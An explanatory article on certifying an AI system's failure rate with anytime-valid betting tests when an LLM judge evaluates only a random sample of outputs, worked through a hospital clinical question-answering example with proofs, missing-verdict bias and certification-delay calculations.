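# Can an LLM judge be run on only a random fraction of outputs? Validity and certification delay

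## Certifying a failure rate from a stream of judged outputs

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads another model's output and returns a verdict, in the simplest case pass or fail. Operators of AI systems use these judges when a mechanical check isn't enough. A short program can compare a number with an answer key, but it cannot tell whether a summary of a patient's notes leaves out something important. With enough verdicts, an operator can also argue that the system's overall failure rate is below some limit, such as 5% of its answers.

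Certifying a failure rate takes many verdicts, and an LLM judge is slow and costs money. An operator with heavy traffic would rather judge one output in ten, picked at random, and still certify the rate. Sequential statistics, which deals with data that arrive one item at a time, addresses whether that certification is valid and how much longer it takes.

### Outputs, scores and a budget

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a regional hospital that runs a clinical question-answering model on its own machines and updates it every week on its own cases. A contract caps the answers that fail a check of dosage, contraindications or guideline citations at 5% of all answers released. The cap applies at all times, so a cluster of failures among the first thousand answers breaches the contract even if the next hundred thousand are clean. It also applies to this hospital's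 answers alone, and data rules stop the hospital from pooling its record with other hospitals'.

In each round, the model produces one output and the operator's software gives it a confidence score. Khosravi and Huo compute this score by sampling five answers to the same question, taking the majority answer and measuring how many of the five agree with it. They then recalibrate the result on held-out data. In their convention, a low score means high confidence. The operator releases the output if its score is at or below a cut-off, called the score threshold, and withholds it otherwise. Raising the threshold therefore releases more outputs, and usually a larger share of those released are faulty.

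The error budget α is the highest failure rate allowed among released outputs, which is 0.05 for the hospital. Nobody knows in advance what failure rate a given threshold will produce. Certifying a threshold means using the verdicts as evidence to reject the hypothesis that its failure rate is α or higher. This evidence can mislead, so the operator also picks an error level δ, the highest probability of a false certificate they will accept. Khosravi and Huo use δ = 0.10 in their main experiments. "Failure" here always means a failing verdict, so how well a certificate reflects the true failure rate depends on the judge's accuracy.

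### Looking at the record every round

An ordinary significance test assumes that the operator fixes the number of outputs beforehand and checks the result once. The hospital checks the result after every output because it wants to start releasing answers as soon as the evidence allows. With an ordinary test, each extra check raises the chance of a false certification.

*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) quantifies the problem for systems that repeatedly generate and check an answer until the check looks favourable. If every look has a probability of at least c of giving a misleadingly good result, whatever happened before, then the probability of at least one such result within T looks is at least 1 − e^(−cT). With c at 1%, this bound is 63% after 100 looks and over 99% after 500. Cho and Sun compare this to p-hacking, where a researcher keeps re-examining noisy data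 until something appears significant. The hospital's case is a little milder, because it would recompute one test on a growing record and successive looks would share most of their data. The errors still accumulate, however, and if a threshold's failure rate is exactly α, an ordinary test repeated indefinitely is certain to certify it eventually.

The operator could divide δ among a planned series of looks, but with thousands of looks each would get a tiny share. An anytime-valid test avoids this division because its error probability δ covers all rounds together. The operator can therefore look at any time and stop for any reason, including that the latest results look good.

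### Evidence as winnings

Statisticians usually build such a test as a betting game. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020), a statistician starts with one unit of wealth and bets repeatedly against the hypothesis being tested. The payoffs are set so that nobody can expect to profit if the hypothesis is true. A large profit is therefore good grounds for rejecting it.

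To test whether a threshold is unsafe, Khosravi and Huo settle the bets on a quantity they call the excess-risk increment, X. If the threshold would release the output and the judge fails it, X is 1 − α, which is 0.95 for the hospital. If the threshold would release the output and the judge passes it, X is −α, or −0.05. If the threshold would withhold the output, X is 0 whatever the verdict. The expected increment is then

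expected X = (probability of release) × (failure rate among released outputs − α).

The expected increment is zero or positive exactly when the threshold is unsafe. A threshold that releases 60% of outputs, of which 2% fail, has an expected increment of 0.6 × (0.02 − 0.05) = −0.018. The threshold's margin is the distance below zero, here 0.018.

Setting X to zero for withheld outputs matters. Khosravi and Huo adapted an earlier method whose statistic runs over all rounds, released or not. On synthetic data with a budget of 10%, the adapted method held the overall failure figure to 4.2%, but the failure rate among released outputs, which is what the hospital's contract concerns, was 14.7%.

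Before each verdict arrives, the player chooses a bet λ. Once it has arrived, the player's wealth is multiplied by 1 − λX, so a pass on a releasable output raises it slightly, a fail cuts it sharply and a withheld output leaves it alone. Starting from one unit, wealth after t rounds is the product

E = (1 − λ₁X₁) × (1 − λ₂X₂) × … × (1 − λₜXₜ).

The bet must follow two rules. First, it must be predictable, meaning that it can depend on earlier rounds but not on the current one. Second, it must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − α), about 1.05 for the hospital, so that a single failure can take all of the player's money but never leave a debt.

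Suppose that the threshold is unsafe. The expected value of X is then zero or more, so the expected value of 1 − λX is at most 1, and no betting strategy makes wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, gives a test based on this fact, because it implies that the probability that wealth *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To see why, consider a player who stops betting on first reaching 1/δ. No round offers an expected gain, so this player's average wealth can never exceed the one unit at the start. If the player reached 1/δ with a probability greater than δ, the winning runs alone would push the average above δ × 1/δ = 1, which is impossible.

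A running measure of evidence with this guarantee is called an e-process, and the operator certifies a threshold when that threshold's e-process reaches 1/δ. The rounds don't have to be similar or independent. The hospital can retrain its model every week and the guarantee still holds, provided each update takes effect only from the following round.

### Six rounds by hand

With α = 0.05 and a constant bet of 0.5, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, a pass on a releasable output multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.025, and a fail multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525.

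| Round | Would the threshold release it? | Verdict | Increment X | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | pass | −0.05 | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| 2 | yes | pass | −0.05 | 1.025 | 1.051 |
| 3 | no | fail | 0 | 1 | 1.051 |
| 4 | yes | pass | −0.05 | 1.025 | 1.077 |
| 5 | yes | fail | 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.565 |
| 6 | yes | pass | −0.05 | 1.025 | 0.580 |

The failure in round 3 does not reduce the player's wealth, since the threshold would have held that output back. The failure in round 5 cancels the gains from about 26 passes. With δ = 0.10, the player needs a wealth of 10, which would take 94 passes in a row from a fresh start. Passes are weak evidence when the budget is small, because a model that fails 5% of the time still passes 95% of the time.

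Real streams contain failures, so the certification delay (the number of rounds before a safe threshold is certified) depends heavily on how far the failure rate is below the tolerated limit. If 2% of releasable outputs fail, a bet of 0.5 increases wealth by about 1.1% per releasable output, and wealth typically reaches 10 after about 200 of them. If 4% fail, the threshold is still safe, but a bet of 0.5 loses in the long run because it breaks even at a failure rate of about 3.7%. A more cautious bet of 0.2 would reach 10 after roughly 2,000 releasable outputs.

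The player does not know the failure rate, so they have to choose a sensible bet from the results so far. Khosravi and Huo take the average increment so far, reverse its sign and divide by (1 − α)². They set the bet to zero if the result is negative and cap it at half the permitted maximum. This rule is very cautious at a 5% budget. The average increment cannot fall below −0.05, so the bet cannot exceed about 0.055, a ninth of the stake in the table. Even with no failures, it would take more than 800 passes to reach a wealth of 10. A poor bet can delay the certificate but cannot make it invalid.

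### From one threshold to a working procedure

An operator does not know beforehand which threshold to test. Khosravi and Huo's procedure, Conformal Selective Acting, therefore tests a grid of thresholds (15 in their experiments) and keeps a separate e-process for each. Each verdict updates the e-process of every threshold that would have released the output. Testing more thresholds raises the chance of a false certificate, so with m thresholds the procedure tests each at error level δ/(2m). For δ = 0.10 and 15 thresholds, an e-process must reach 300 before its threshold is certified. The operator deploys the largest certified threshold, which releases the most outputs, and releases nothing while no threshold is certified.

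The split raises the required wealth from 10 to 300, but because wealth grows by multiplication, this takes only about two and a half times as many passes. At the bet used in the table, a run with no failures reaches 10 after 94 passes and 300 after 231.

Deploying the certified threshold requires assumptions that the betting game alone did not. The failure rate must not fall as the threshold rises, and a threshold that was safe when certified must stay safe. Weekly retraining could break the second condition, so Khosravi and Huo offer a variant that cancels all certificates at preset times and starts again. Each restart uses up roughly 100 to 400 rounds. If the assumptions hold, they guarantee with probability at least 1 − 2δ that the realised failure rate among released outputs stays, at every round, below α plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of outputs released.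 A contract that requires a failure rate of at most 5% from the first hundred answers onward would need a slightly stronger guarantee.

The procedure runs the judge on every output, including those it withholds, because it needs judgments of withheld outputs to certify a more permissive threshold. Suppose the deployed threshold is 0.2 and the operator wants to move to 0.3. Whether the operator can do so depends on the outputs with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, all of which are currently withheld. If the judge evaluated only released outputs, the certificate for 0.2 would remain valid, but the system could never advance beyond it. At the start, with no threshold certified and nothing released, the judge would have no outputs to evaluate unless a calibration phase before deployment had already produced a first certificate.

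If a judge reads every output before it has to go out, the operator can simply withhold the failures and needs no threshold. Conformal Selective Acting decides whether to release each output before seeing the verdict, so it also suits an operator who cannot wait for the judge. It suits even better an operator who cannot afford a verdict on most outputs and needs another way to decide what to do with them.

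### What a verdict costs

Checking outputs takes little time in most of Khosravi and Huo's own experiments because the checks are mechanical. On mathematics problems, comparing the model's answer with the correct one takes 59 microseconds, and updating all 15 e-processes takes another 7 microseconds. Generating the answer takes about 17 seconds, so there is no reason to skip checking any output.

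An LLM judge is much slower than an exact-match check. Khosravi and Huo leave LLM judges out of their main experiments, but in an appendix they replace the exact match with a seven-billion-parameter language model, small by current standards. They measure 3.16 seconds per call, more than 50,000 times as long as the exact match takes. At that speed, checking a stream of 2,000 outputs takes an hour and three quarters instead of about a tenth of a second.

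Companies that sell monitoring tools for AI applications already expect customers to judge only a fraction of outputs. Amazon's agent-monitoring service lets operators judge between 0.01% and 100% of sessions, with a default of 10% in the web console, according to AWS's *Create online evaluation*. AWS's *SamplingConfig* gives the purpose as managing the volume and cost of evaluation. Databricks' *Set up production monitoring* recommends rates between 5% and 20% for complex LLM judges. LangChain uses 10% as its example of a setting that controls costs. Fiddler, whose sampling feature is still in private preview, estimates that a 10% rate removes about 90% of judge calls, and advises customers to keep at least about 1,000 judged traces (records of single runs) in each monitoring period.

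Two of these companies also advise against sampling for some uses. Databricks recommends judging every output for safety and security checks, and Fiddler recommends the same for compliance work and for guardrails, which are checks meant to stop individual bad outputs. The advice is plainly right for guardrails, since a judge cannot stop an output it doesn't check. The hospital's contract is compliance work, but it limits a failure rate, and a sample can support a claim about a rate without catching every failure. The operator needs to know how to draw the sample so that the certificate still holds, and how long the certificate will then take.

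The simplest method is to judge each output independently with probability π, the verification rate. Under Khosravi and Huo's sparse-verifier theorem, the certificate remains valid and the bound on the delay is multiplied by 1/π. An operator can instead favour outputs whose verdicts are likely to be most informative, judge more heavily in some periods than in others, or run a cheaper judge on every output and account for its mistakes.

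## The case for a random coin: why the certificate stays valid

The hospital could toss a biased coin for each of its model's answers, with B = 1 for heads (probability π) and B = 0 for tails, and send the answer to the judge only on heads. At π = 0.1 the judge evaluates about a tenth of the answers, and the hospital has to decide how to count the rest in the betting game. Counting them as passes would raise the player's wealth without evidence, but counting them as failures would rule out a certificate.

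Khosravi and Huo replace the increment X with a weighted increment:

weighted X = (B/π) × X.

If the coin lands tails, the weighted increment is 0 and wealth does not change. If it lands heads, the weighted increment is the ordinary increment divided by π. For the hospital at π = 0.1, each answer the judge reads stands in for ten, so a judged pass on a releasable answer counts as −0.5 instead of −0.05, and a judged fail as 9.5 instead of 0.95. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting because it divides each observed result by the probability of observing it.

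Part (i) of the sparse-verifier theorem states that, if the threshold is unsafe, wealth built from weighted increments is still a nonnegative supermartingale, meaning that it never falls below zero and its expected value after the next round is never higher than its present value. Part (ii) states that every anytime-valid guarantee of the full procedure carries over unchanged. Both hold at any sampling rate above zero, so a 1% sample gives as valid a certificate as a 50% sample. Sampling does delay certification, and the theorem's remaining part bounds that delay.

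### The proof, step by step

The first step is to show that weighting doesn't change the expected increment. The coin is independent of the verdict, so the expected weighted increment is (1/π) × π × (expected X), which equals the expected X. At π = 0.1, for example, the increment is ten times as large a tenth of the time and zero otherwise. For an unsafe threshold, the expected X is zero or more, so the expected weighted increment is too.

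Wealth must also never go negative. A weighted failure is much larger than an ordinary one, so Khosravi and Huo lower the cap on the bet from 1/(1 − α) to π_min/(1 − α), where π_min is the lowest verification rate the operator uses. At a constant 10% verification rate, the hospital's cap falls from about 1.05 to about 0.105.

Without the lower cap, two judged failures in a row could certify the threshold. Suppose the hospital kept its old bet of 0.5. A judged failure would multiply wealth by 1 − 0.5 × 9.5 = −3.75. A second failure would multiply it by −3.75 again and leave the player with about 14 units, above the target of 10.

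The player still fixes the bet λ before the round, so the expected factor is 1 − λ × (expected weighted X). If the threshold is unsafe, this is at most 1, which gives the supermartingale property.

Ville's inequality requires only these properties and a starting wealth of one unit, so it still applies when the judge reads a random fraction of outputs. The operator can keep the target at 1/δ despite the missing verdicts.

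The rest of Conformal Selective Acting can stay as it was. Its guarantee that the realised failure rate stays below α plus a shrinking term also carries over, under the same assumptions. (Some of Khosravi and Huo's simulated streams did break their limit at low rates, which a later section examines.)

The realised failure rate in this guarantee covers every released output, including those the judge never read, each scored by the verdict the judge would have given. The shrinking term depends on how many outputs the operator has released, not on how many the judge has read. After 10,000 released answers at π = 0.1, the hospital has only about 1,000 verdicts, yet the term is as small as it would be with all 10,000. The e-process has already accounted for the uncertainty from sampling by the time it certifies a threshold, so the shrinking term covers only bad luck afterwards. For example, a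 threshold with a true failure rate of 4% can still have a run of failures.

### With a constant rate, the weights cancel

If π never changes, the hospital can leave the weights out. On a judged round the player's wealth is multiplied by

1 − λ × (X/π) = 1 − (λ/π) × X.

Betting λ on the weighted increment is therefore the same as betting λ/π on the ordinary one. With λ = 0.05 and π = 0.1, a pass multiplies wealth by 1.025 and a fail by 0.525, as a bet of 0.5 did in the six rounds worked by hand. The cap on λ is lower, but it doesn't restrict λ/π any further, because λ is below π/(1 − α) whenever λ/π is below the usual cap of 1/(1 − α). The hospital can run the original procedure on the answers the judge reads and skip the rest.

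The theorem makes sense intuitively because random selection doesn't change the expected failure rate. If 6% of releasable answers fail, then on average 6% of a random selection of them also fail. Skipping answers at random only reduces how many the judge checks.

The weights also cancel when the rate changes over time, provided the operator sets each rate before the output appears. Suppose the hospital judges 20% of answers by day and 5% by night. The effective bet is then λ/0.2 or λ/0.05, and the player knows which before the round starts. Khosravi and Huo's cap is stricter than necessary here because it uses the lowest rate, which limits the daytime effective bet to about 0.26, a quarter of the usual maximum. A cap based on the current rate would also keep wealth from going negative.

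An independent coin makes it very unlikely that the judged answers line up for long with any pattern in the failure rate. Judging every tenth answer is also a legitimate strategy in the betting game, since it amounts to betting zero on the other nine, but it lacks this protection. The hypothesis under test is that the threshold is unsafe in every round, so evidence against it may come from just some of the rounds. If every tenth answer came from the same well-run ward, the certificate would describe only that ward.

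Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) proposed the same design for election audits in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, with each paper ballot included independently with a fixed probability. Officials then need no list of all the ballots, each polling place can draw its own sample, and the audit can start on election night before anyone knows the margins. They calculated that a 1% sample, with a 5% limit on the risk of confirming a wrong result, would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the 2016 US presidential result in 42 states, if the reported margins were right. Similarly, an operator with several servers can have each server toss its own coins, without knowing in advance how many outputs there will be that day.

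### When the rate depends on the output

The operator does need weights if the chance of judging an output depends on the output itself. An operator might, for instance, judge difficult answers less often because they are longer and cost more to judge. Suppose that 80% of outputs are routine and fail 0.5% of the time, while 20% are difficult and fail 8% of the time. The operator judges 12% of the routine outputs and 2% of the difficult ones. Out of 100,000 releasable outputs, the expected numbers are:

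| | Routine | Difficult | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| True failures | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Judged outputs | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Judged failures | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Judged failures ÷ verification rate | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

The raw failure rate among judged outputs is 0.8% (80 in 10,000), but the true rate is 2%. Dividing each group's failures by its own verification rate recovers the 2%.

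With a 5% budget this error would do no harm, because the threshold is safe at either figure. But if the difficult outputs failed 32% of the time, the true failure rate would be 6.8%, which breaks the hospital's contract, while the raw rate among judged outputs would be only about 1.8%. A player who ignored the weights and bet 0.5 on each judged output would typically reach a wealth of 10 after about 180 verdicts, and the hospital would certify an unsafe threshold.

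Khosravi and Huo's theorem does not cover this case because it requires the operator to fix the rate before the output appears. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) give the missing argument in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*. They let the operator use past data to choose a rule that gives each output its own rate, with a floor above zero. Their proof first holds the output fixed, so the coin lands heads with a known probability, and dividing by that probability cancels it. Averaging over all possible outputs then gives the true expected loss. They assume that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but this step doesn't use that assumption, so it also works for the hospital's changing model.

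Khosravi and Huo weight the whole increment, including the budget α, while Xu and colleagues weight only the failure. In the second version, the player's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ × (α − (B/π) × failure), where "failure" is 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass. With α = 0.05, π = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, an output that nobody judges multiplies wealth by 1.0025, the same as a pass. A judged failure offsets this growth on average, because it reduces wealth by about ten times as much as it would without the weight. The weights therefore do not cancel in this version, even at a constant judging rate. If the operator left them out at π = 0.1 but kept the unread outputs in the calculation, any threshold with a failure rate under 50% would appear to meet the 5% budget.

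The floor on the rate is essential when the rate depends on the output. If the hospital never judges answers above a certain length, no weighting can recover their failure rate, because there are no verdicts to weight. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) imposes a similar condition on a wide class of online experiments. Every choice under study must have a positive probability, which excludes algorithms that pick one option with certainty given the past.

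Above that floor, the rate can depend on anything the operator knows before the verdict, such as the answer's length, topic or confidence score. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), for example, the decision to request an audit depends only on the case and a proxy score, so weighting removes the selection effect. The rate cannot depend on the verdict, or on hints about the verdict that the operator leaves out of the weights. If the operator has an answer judged because a doctor complained about it, the verdict should stay out of the wealth calculation unless the coin also picked that answer. Varying the rate within these limits keeps the certificate valid, but it may not benefit the operator.

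### Verdicts that never arrive

The argument so far assumes that the judge returns a verdict whenever the coin lands heads. In practice, an LLM judge may time out, refuse, or return text that the software cannot read as a pass or a fail. Verdicts missing at random only lower the effective verification rate, but if they are missing more often for faulty outputs, the result can be a false certificate.

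Suppose a fifth of the hospital's releasable answers are long and fail 20% of the time, while the rest fail 2% of the time. The overall failure rate is 5.6%, so the threshold is unsafe. If the judge times out on half of the long answers, only 4.0% of the verdicts that arrive are failures, and the threshold looks safe. Dividing by π does not correct this, because the probability of getting a verdict on a long answer is π/2, and the operator doesn't know that.

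*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps of this kind when five LLM judges scored 1,200 responses from a dental hygiene coaching model on seven measures. One judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, left 137 scores missing across 125 responses, and the gaps clustered in longer prompts. It gave no correctness score for 57 responses, nearly 5% of the total. The three locally run judges used settings meant to remove randomness, and reruns reproduced the same gaps.

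*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of tool-using AI agents, provides more reassuring evidence. About 3.3% of judge calls still had no verdict after two retries, but these were spread evenly across difficulty levels. That makes a serious bias less likely but doesn't rule it out, because within each level, the outputs a judge cannot handle could still be the faulty ones.

Even a modest bias matters when the budget is small. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) covers 52,500 judgments by seven models, and 94.2% of the judgments were readable. The choice of whether to count the unreadable ones as positive, count them as negative or drop them changed a model's error rate by at most 6.1 percentage points, and by less than 2 points for five of the seven models. These are the judges' own error rates, but a 2-point shift in a measured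 failure rate could decide whether a threshold passes a 5% budget.

The safe course is to count every missing verdict as a fail. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judges' verdicts change when the prompt is reworded, includes a similar check that counts every refusal against the judge. In the betting game, a fail produces the largest possible increment, so the recorded increment is never lower than the true one and the certificate stays valid no matter why verdicts are missing. However, this can overstate the failure rate. If 3.3% of verdicts are missing and 2% of the rest are fails, the recorded failure rate is 5.2%, and the hospital cannot certify a threshold that is in fact comfortably safe.

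If the operator can recognise the troublesome outputs beforehand, for example by their length, it can also withhold them all. Withheld outputs don't affect wealth, so the gaps no longer matter, but some of the hospital's questions then go unanswered.

Late verdicts are easier to deal with. Khosravi and Huo allow the operator to queue outputs and judge them in batches. The operator should still enter the verdicts in the order the outputs appeared. If faulty answers take longer to judge and the software enters each verdict on arrival, the passes come in first, and wealth may reach its target before the failures are counted.

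### Past coins and the deployed threshold

Khosravi and Huo make a slip in their proof of part (ii) when they argue that the coin affects only which e-processes get an update, not the threshold the operator deploys. They use this claim to carry over the bound on the realised failure rate. But in their algorithm the operator deploys the largest certified threshold, and certification depends on the e-processes, so past coin tosses help determine the threshold. Two hospitals with identical models and questions but different coin tosses could therefore release different answers.

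The argument can be repaired because it only requires that the current coin have no effect on the current threshold, and the software sets the threshold before it tosses the coin. The repair is to include all past coins in the known history, the record of past events on which each round's expected values are conditional. Khosravi and Huo already use this larger history for part (i), and it also works for part (ii). Given this history, the deployed threshold is a known number and the current coin is still independent of the verdict. By Ville's inequality, all deployed thresholds are safe with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as they are all safe, the expected increment for released outputs is never above zero, and the original bound follows.

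Whether a test is valid can depend on what its history includes. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) shows this with a test of whether a sequence of zeros and ones is random. The test's wealth is a valid e-process for someone who sees only certain summary statistics of the data. Choe and Ramdas ran the test on truly random sequences and stopped each run at the first five zeros in a row, a rule that requires seeing the raw data. A valid e-process would have average wealth of at most 1 at stopping, but the average over 10,000 runs was 1.39. An operator whose decisions depend on past coins likewise needs a proof in which the history includes those coins.

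The larger history also slightly changes what "safe" means. Khosravi and Huo treat the expected increment as the same whether or not one knows the past coins, which is true if the coins don't influence later outputs. At the hospital they may well do so, because the model retrains every week on the hospital's own cases and only judged answers come with a verdict to learn from. Waudby-Smith and colleagues normally assume that future cases don't depend on earlier random choices. They note that without this assumption their inference still covers a well-defined quantity, but that quantity is conditional on the choices actually made.

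The hospital's certificate then applies to the model trained on the answers the coins selected, not to the model that full verification would have produced. That fits the contract, which covers the answers the hospital actually releases. But the assumption that a certified threshold stays safe must now hold for a model that learns from a tenth as many verdicts.

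## The price of the coin: certification takes 1/π times as long

The hospital releases nothing until it has certified a threshold, so a valid certificate is of little use if it takes a year to obtain. Before cutting its verification rate to 10%, the hospital will want to know how many more answers will arrive before it can certify a threshold.

Suppose the hospital tests a single threshold that releases every answer, and 2% of answers fail. With a budget of α = 0.05, the margin is 0.03. The hospital accepts an error level of δ = 0.05, so the player's wealth has to reach 20.

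### When the judge reads everything

Wealth grows by multiplication, so it is easier to follow its natural logarithm, which has to climb from 0 to log(1/δ), here about 3.00. Khosravi and Huo bound the delay from above by showing that the logarithm climbs at some minimum speed. With a bet of λ, it rises on average by at least

λ × margin − λ² × (average of X²)

per round, provided that λX stays between −1/2 and 1/2. The first term is the player's average profit. The second is the cost of volatility: a player who loses half their money and then gains 50% on the rest ends up with only three quarters of what they had.

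X is never larger than 1 in size, so Khosravi and Huo replace the average of X² with 1. The best bet is then half the margin, and the climb is at least margin²/4 per round. Wealth can overshoot the target on the last step, but its logarithm does so by at most 1, which gives

expected delay ≤ 4 × (log(1/δ) + 1) / margin².

For the hospital, this comes to about 17,760 rounds. The bound holds even if the failure rate varies, for example because the model changes every week, as long as the margin is at least 0.03 in every round.

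Khosravi and Huo's lower bound depends on how much evidence one verdict gives. A pass is 0.98/0.95 = 1.032 times as likely at a failure rate of 2% as at 5%, the lowest unsafe rate. A fail is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 times as likely. The average logarithm of this ratio, when the true rate is 2%, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

0.98 × log(0.98/0.95) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.05) = 0.01214.

Khosravi and Huo prove a lower bound on the average number of verdicts needed by any test that certifies an unsafe threshold with probability at most δ and a safe one with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is the KL divergence between two coins, one landing heads with probability 1 − δ and the other with probability δ, divided by the KL divergence of a single verdict. With δ = 0.05, it is 2.65/0.01214, or about 218 verdicts.

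Both bounds grow in proportion to log(1/δ)/margin² when δ and the margin are small, which is why Khosravi and Huo call their procedure rate-optimal. But in the hospital's case the upper bound is 81 times the lower one, so the bounds are little help in predicting how long the hospital will wait.

### What the weights do to the upper bound

Part (iii) of the sparse-verifier theorem repeats the upper-bound argument with weighted increments. Weighting leaves the average increment alone but makes it more volatile. At π = 0.1 the square of the increment is a hundred times as large a tenth of the time, so the average square rises tenfold. In general, the ceiling on the average square rises from 1 to 1/π, and the average climb per round is at least

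λ × margin − λ²/π.

The best bet is now π × margin/2 and the climb is at least π × margin²/4. Dividing as before gives

expected delay ≤ 4 × (log(1/δ) + 1) / (π × margin²),

which is the old bound multiplied by 1/π. For the hospital at π = 0.1, it is about 177,600 rounds.

The player bets a tenth as much, but each judged increment is ten times as large, so each judged round has the same effect as before. The player is slowed only by having a tenth as many judged rounds, so certification takes 1/π times as long, rather than 1/π² times.

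The theorem compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't by itself establish how the delay changes. If the bound for judging every output were far too high and the bound for sampling nearly exact, the true delay could grow by a factor much larger than 1/π. If instead the sampling bound were far too high and the other nearly exact, sampling might add almost no delay. Khosravi and Huo word part (iii) as a claim about the bound, but they introduce their experiments as if the theorem predicted that the delay itself grows by a factor of 1/π. That stronger claim is correct for a stationary stream (one whose outputs are independent and keep the same failure rate), but it needs a different argument.

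### The delay itself

At a constant rate, a tail leaves wealth unchanged and a head plays the original game with a bet of λ/π. In a stationary stream, the judged outputs are statistically the same as an unsampled stream. Suppose certification takes N verdicts. Under full verification, the hospital certifies in round N. Under sampling it certifies in the round of the Nth head, and the average gap from one head to the next is 1/π rounds. The coin is independent of the verdicts, so

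expected delay at rate π = (expected delay under full verification) / π.

The factor of 1/π is exact for every δ and every margin. It also holds for any betting rule, if the player uses the same rule on the judged outputs that they would have used on all outputs.

The best constant bet for the hospital is 0.63, which multiplies wealth by 1.032 after a pass and by 0.4 after a fail. These factors are the two likelihood ratios from the lower bound, so log wealth grows on average by exactly the KL divergence, 0.01214, per verdict. It has to grow by 3.00, so the average of N is about 247 verdicts. Wealth can overshoot the target by at most the gain from one pass, which adds fewer than three verdicts to the average.

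Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025) prove in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* that no betting strategy, even one that varies the bet, has a lower expected delay than log(1/δ) divided by the growth rate of the best constant bet. At π = 0.1, the hospital therefore needs the same 247 verdicts but waits about 2,470 rounds for them.

The failure rate matters at least as much as the coin. With the same budget and error level, and the best bet in each case:

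| True failure rate | KL divergence per verdict | Verdicts needed | Rounds at π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02474 | 121 | 1,210 |
| 2% | 0.01214 | 247 | 2,470 |
| 3% | 0.00488 | 613 | 6,130 |
| 4% | 0.00113 | 2,660 | 26,600 |

An operator who judges every output of a model that fails 4% of the time waits longer for certification than one who judges only a tenth of the outputs of a model that fails 2% of the time.

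These figures are averages, and individual runs vary a lot. With the best bet, the hospital can certify after 97 passes in a row, which happens about one time in seven, but each fail adds about 29 to the passes it needs. Half of all runs finish within about 190 verdicts, and one in twenty takes more than about 580. The standard deviation is about 172 verdicts. At π = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 1,720 rounds. Nearly all of that comes from random variation in the verdicts, multiplied by ten, and the coin's randomness adds only about six rounds.

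The hospital's real procedure takes longer because it tests 15 thresholds and so needs a wealth of 300 at δ = 0.10. Reaching that wealth takes about 470 verdicts on releasable answers. If the threshold releases 60% of answers, the judge has to read about 780 to find that many, and at π = 0.1 the hospital waits about 7,800 rounds.

The factor of 1/π is exact only if the failure rate stays constant. If the hospital produces 500 answers a week and verifies all of them, it collects 247 verdicts in half a week, before the next retraining. At π = 0.1, the same number takes five weeks, during which the model changes several times. If retraining improves the model, the later verdicts are more favourable and certification takes less than ten times as long. If the model gets worse, certification takes more than ten times as long, and the threshold may stop being safe before the hospital can certify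 it.

### Why the theorem's figure is so high

The theorem's bound of 17,760 rounds is 72 times the 247 that the hospital needs. Most of the gap comes from the bet. The average of X² in this example is 0.0205, because 98% of increments are only −0.05, but the proof replaces it with 1. The player therefore bets 0.015 instead of 0.63, as if the game were about fifty times as volatile as it is. At that bet the actual delay would be about 6,690 rounds, 27 times as long as necessary. The proof also understates how fast wealth grows at this bet by a factor of two, and its allowance for overshooting the target adds another third to the bound.

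Using the true average of X² removes most of the excess. The largest bet the proof's inequality allows is about 0.53, and with that bet the same argument gives a bound of 395 rounds. At π = 0.1 the bound is 3,950 rounds, ten times as many, so the looseness doesn't affect the ratio.

Large constants are common in proofs of this kind. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) uses a betting test to check whether a model treats two groups equally on average. Its bound on the expected delay is about (81/Δ²) × log(162/(Δ²δ)), where Δ is the difference between the groups. For a difference of 0.03 and δ = 0.05, this is nearly 1.4 million observations. Khosravi and Huo also give a high-probability bound with a constant of 2,048. In the hospital's case, it guarantees a certificate within 13.6 million rounds in 95% of runs, when about 580 would be enough. An operator should therefore estimate the delay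 from the KL divergence, using a cautious guess at the failure rate, and treat these theorems as proof that the delay is finite and scales in the right way.

### Betting without knowing the margin

Khosravi and Huo state that their practical rule, which sets the bet from the average increment so far, achieves the same rate as the best bet in their proof. However, the proof covers only fixed bets, and choosing the best one requires knowing the margin.

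*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) shows that the claim cannot hold with a single constant for every margin. Suppose a test keeps δ fixed and is sure to certify every safe threshold eventually, however small the margin. As the failure rate approaches the budget, there are always cases in which the test's expected delay is at least of order log log(1/KL)/KL, where KL is the divergence per verdict. The extra log log(1/KL) factor hardly matters in practice, since it is about 1.5 in the hospital's case and only 2.6 when the KL divergence is one in a million. It applies to the number of verdicts, so it doesn't change the 1/π ratio.

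The practical rule's caution delays certification far more. At a failure rate of 2% the rule settles on a bet of about 0.033, which raises the number of verdicts needed from 247 to about 3,040. Waudby-Smith and colleagues analyse a better method called a universal portfolio, which in effect spreads the starting money over all constant bets and lets the successful ones grow. They cite a limit on how far such a portfolio can fall behind the best constant bet, and under that limit the hospital would need at most about 570 verdicts on average. At π = 0.1 that is 5,700 rounds, against 30,400 for Khosravi and Huo's rule.

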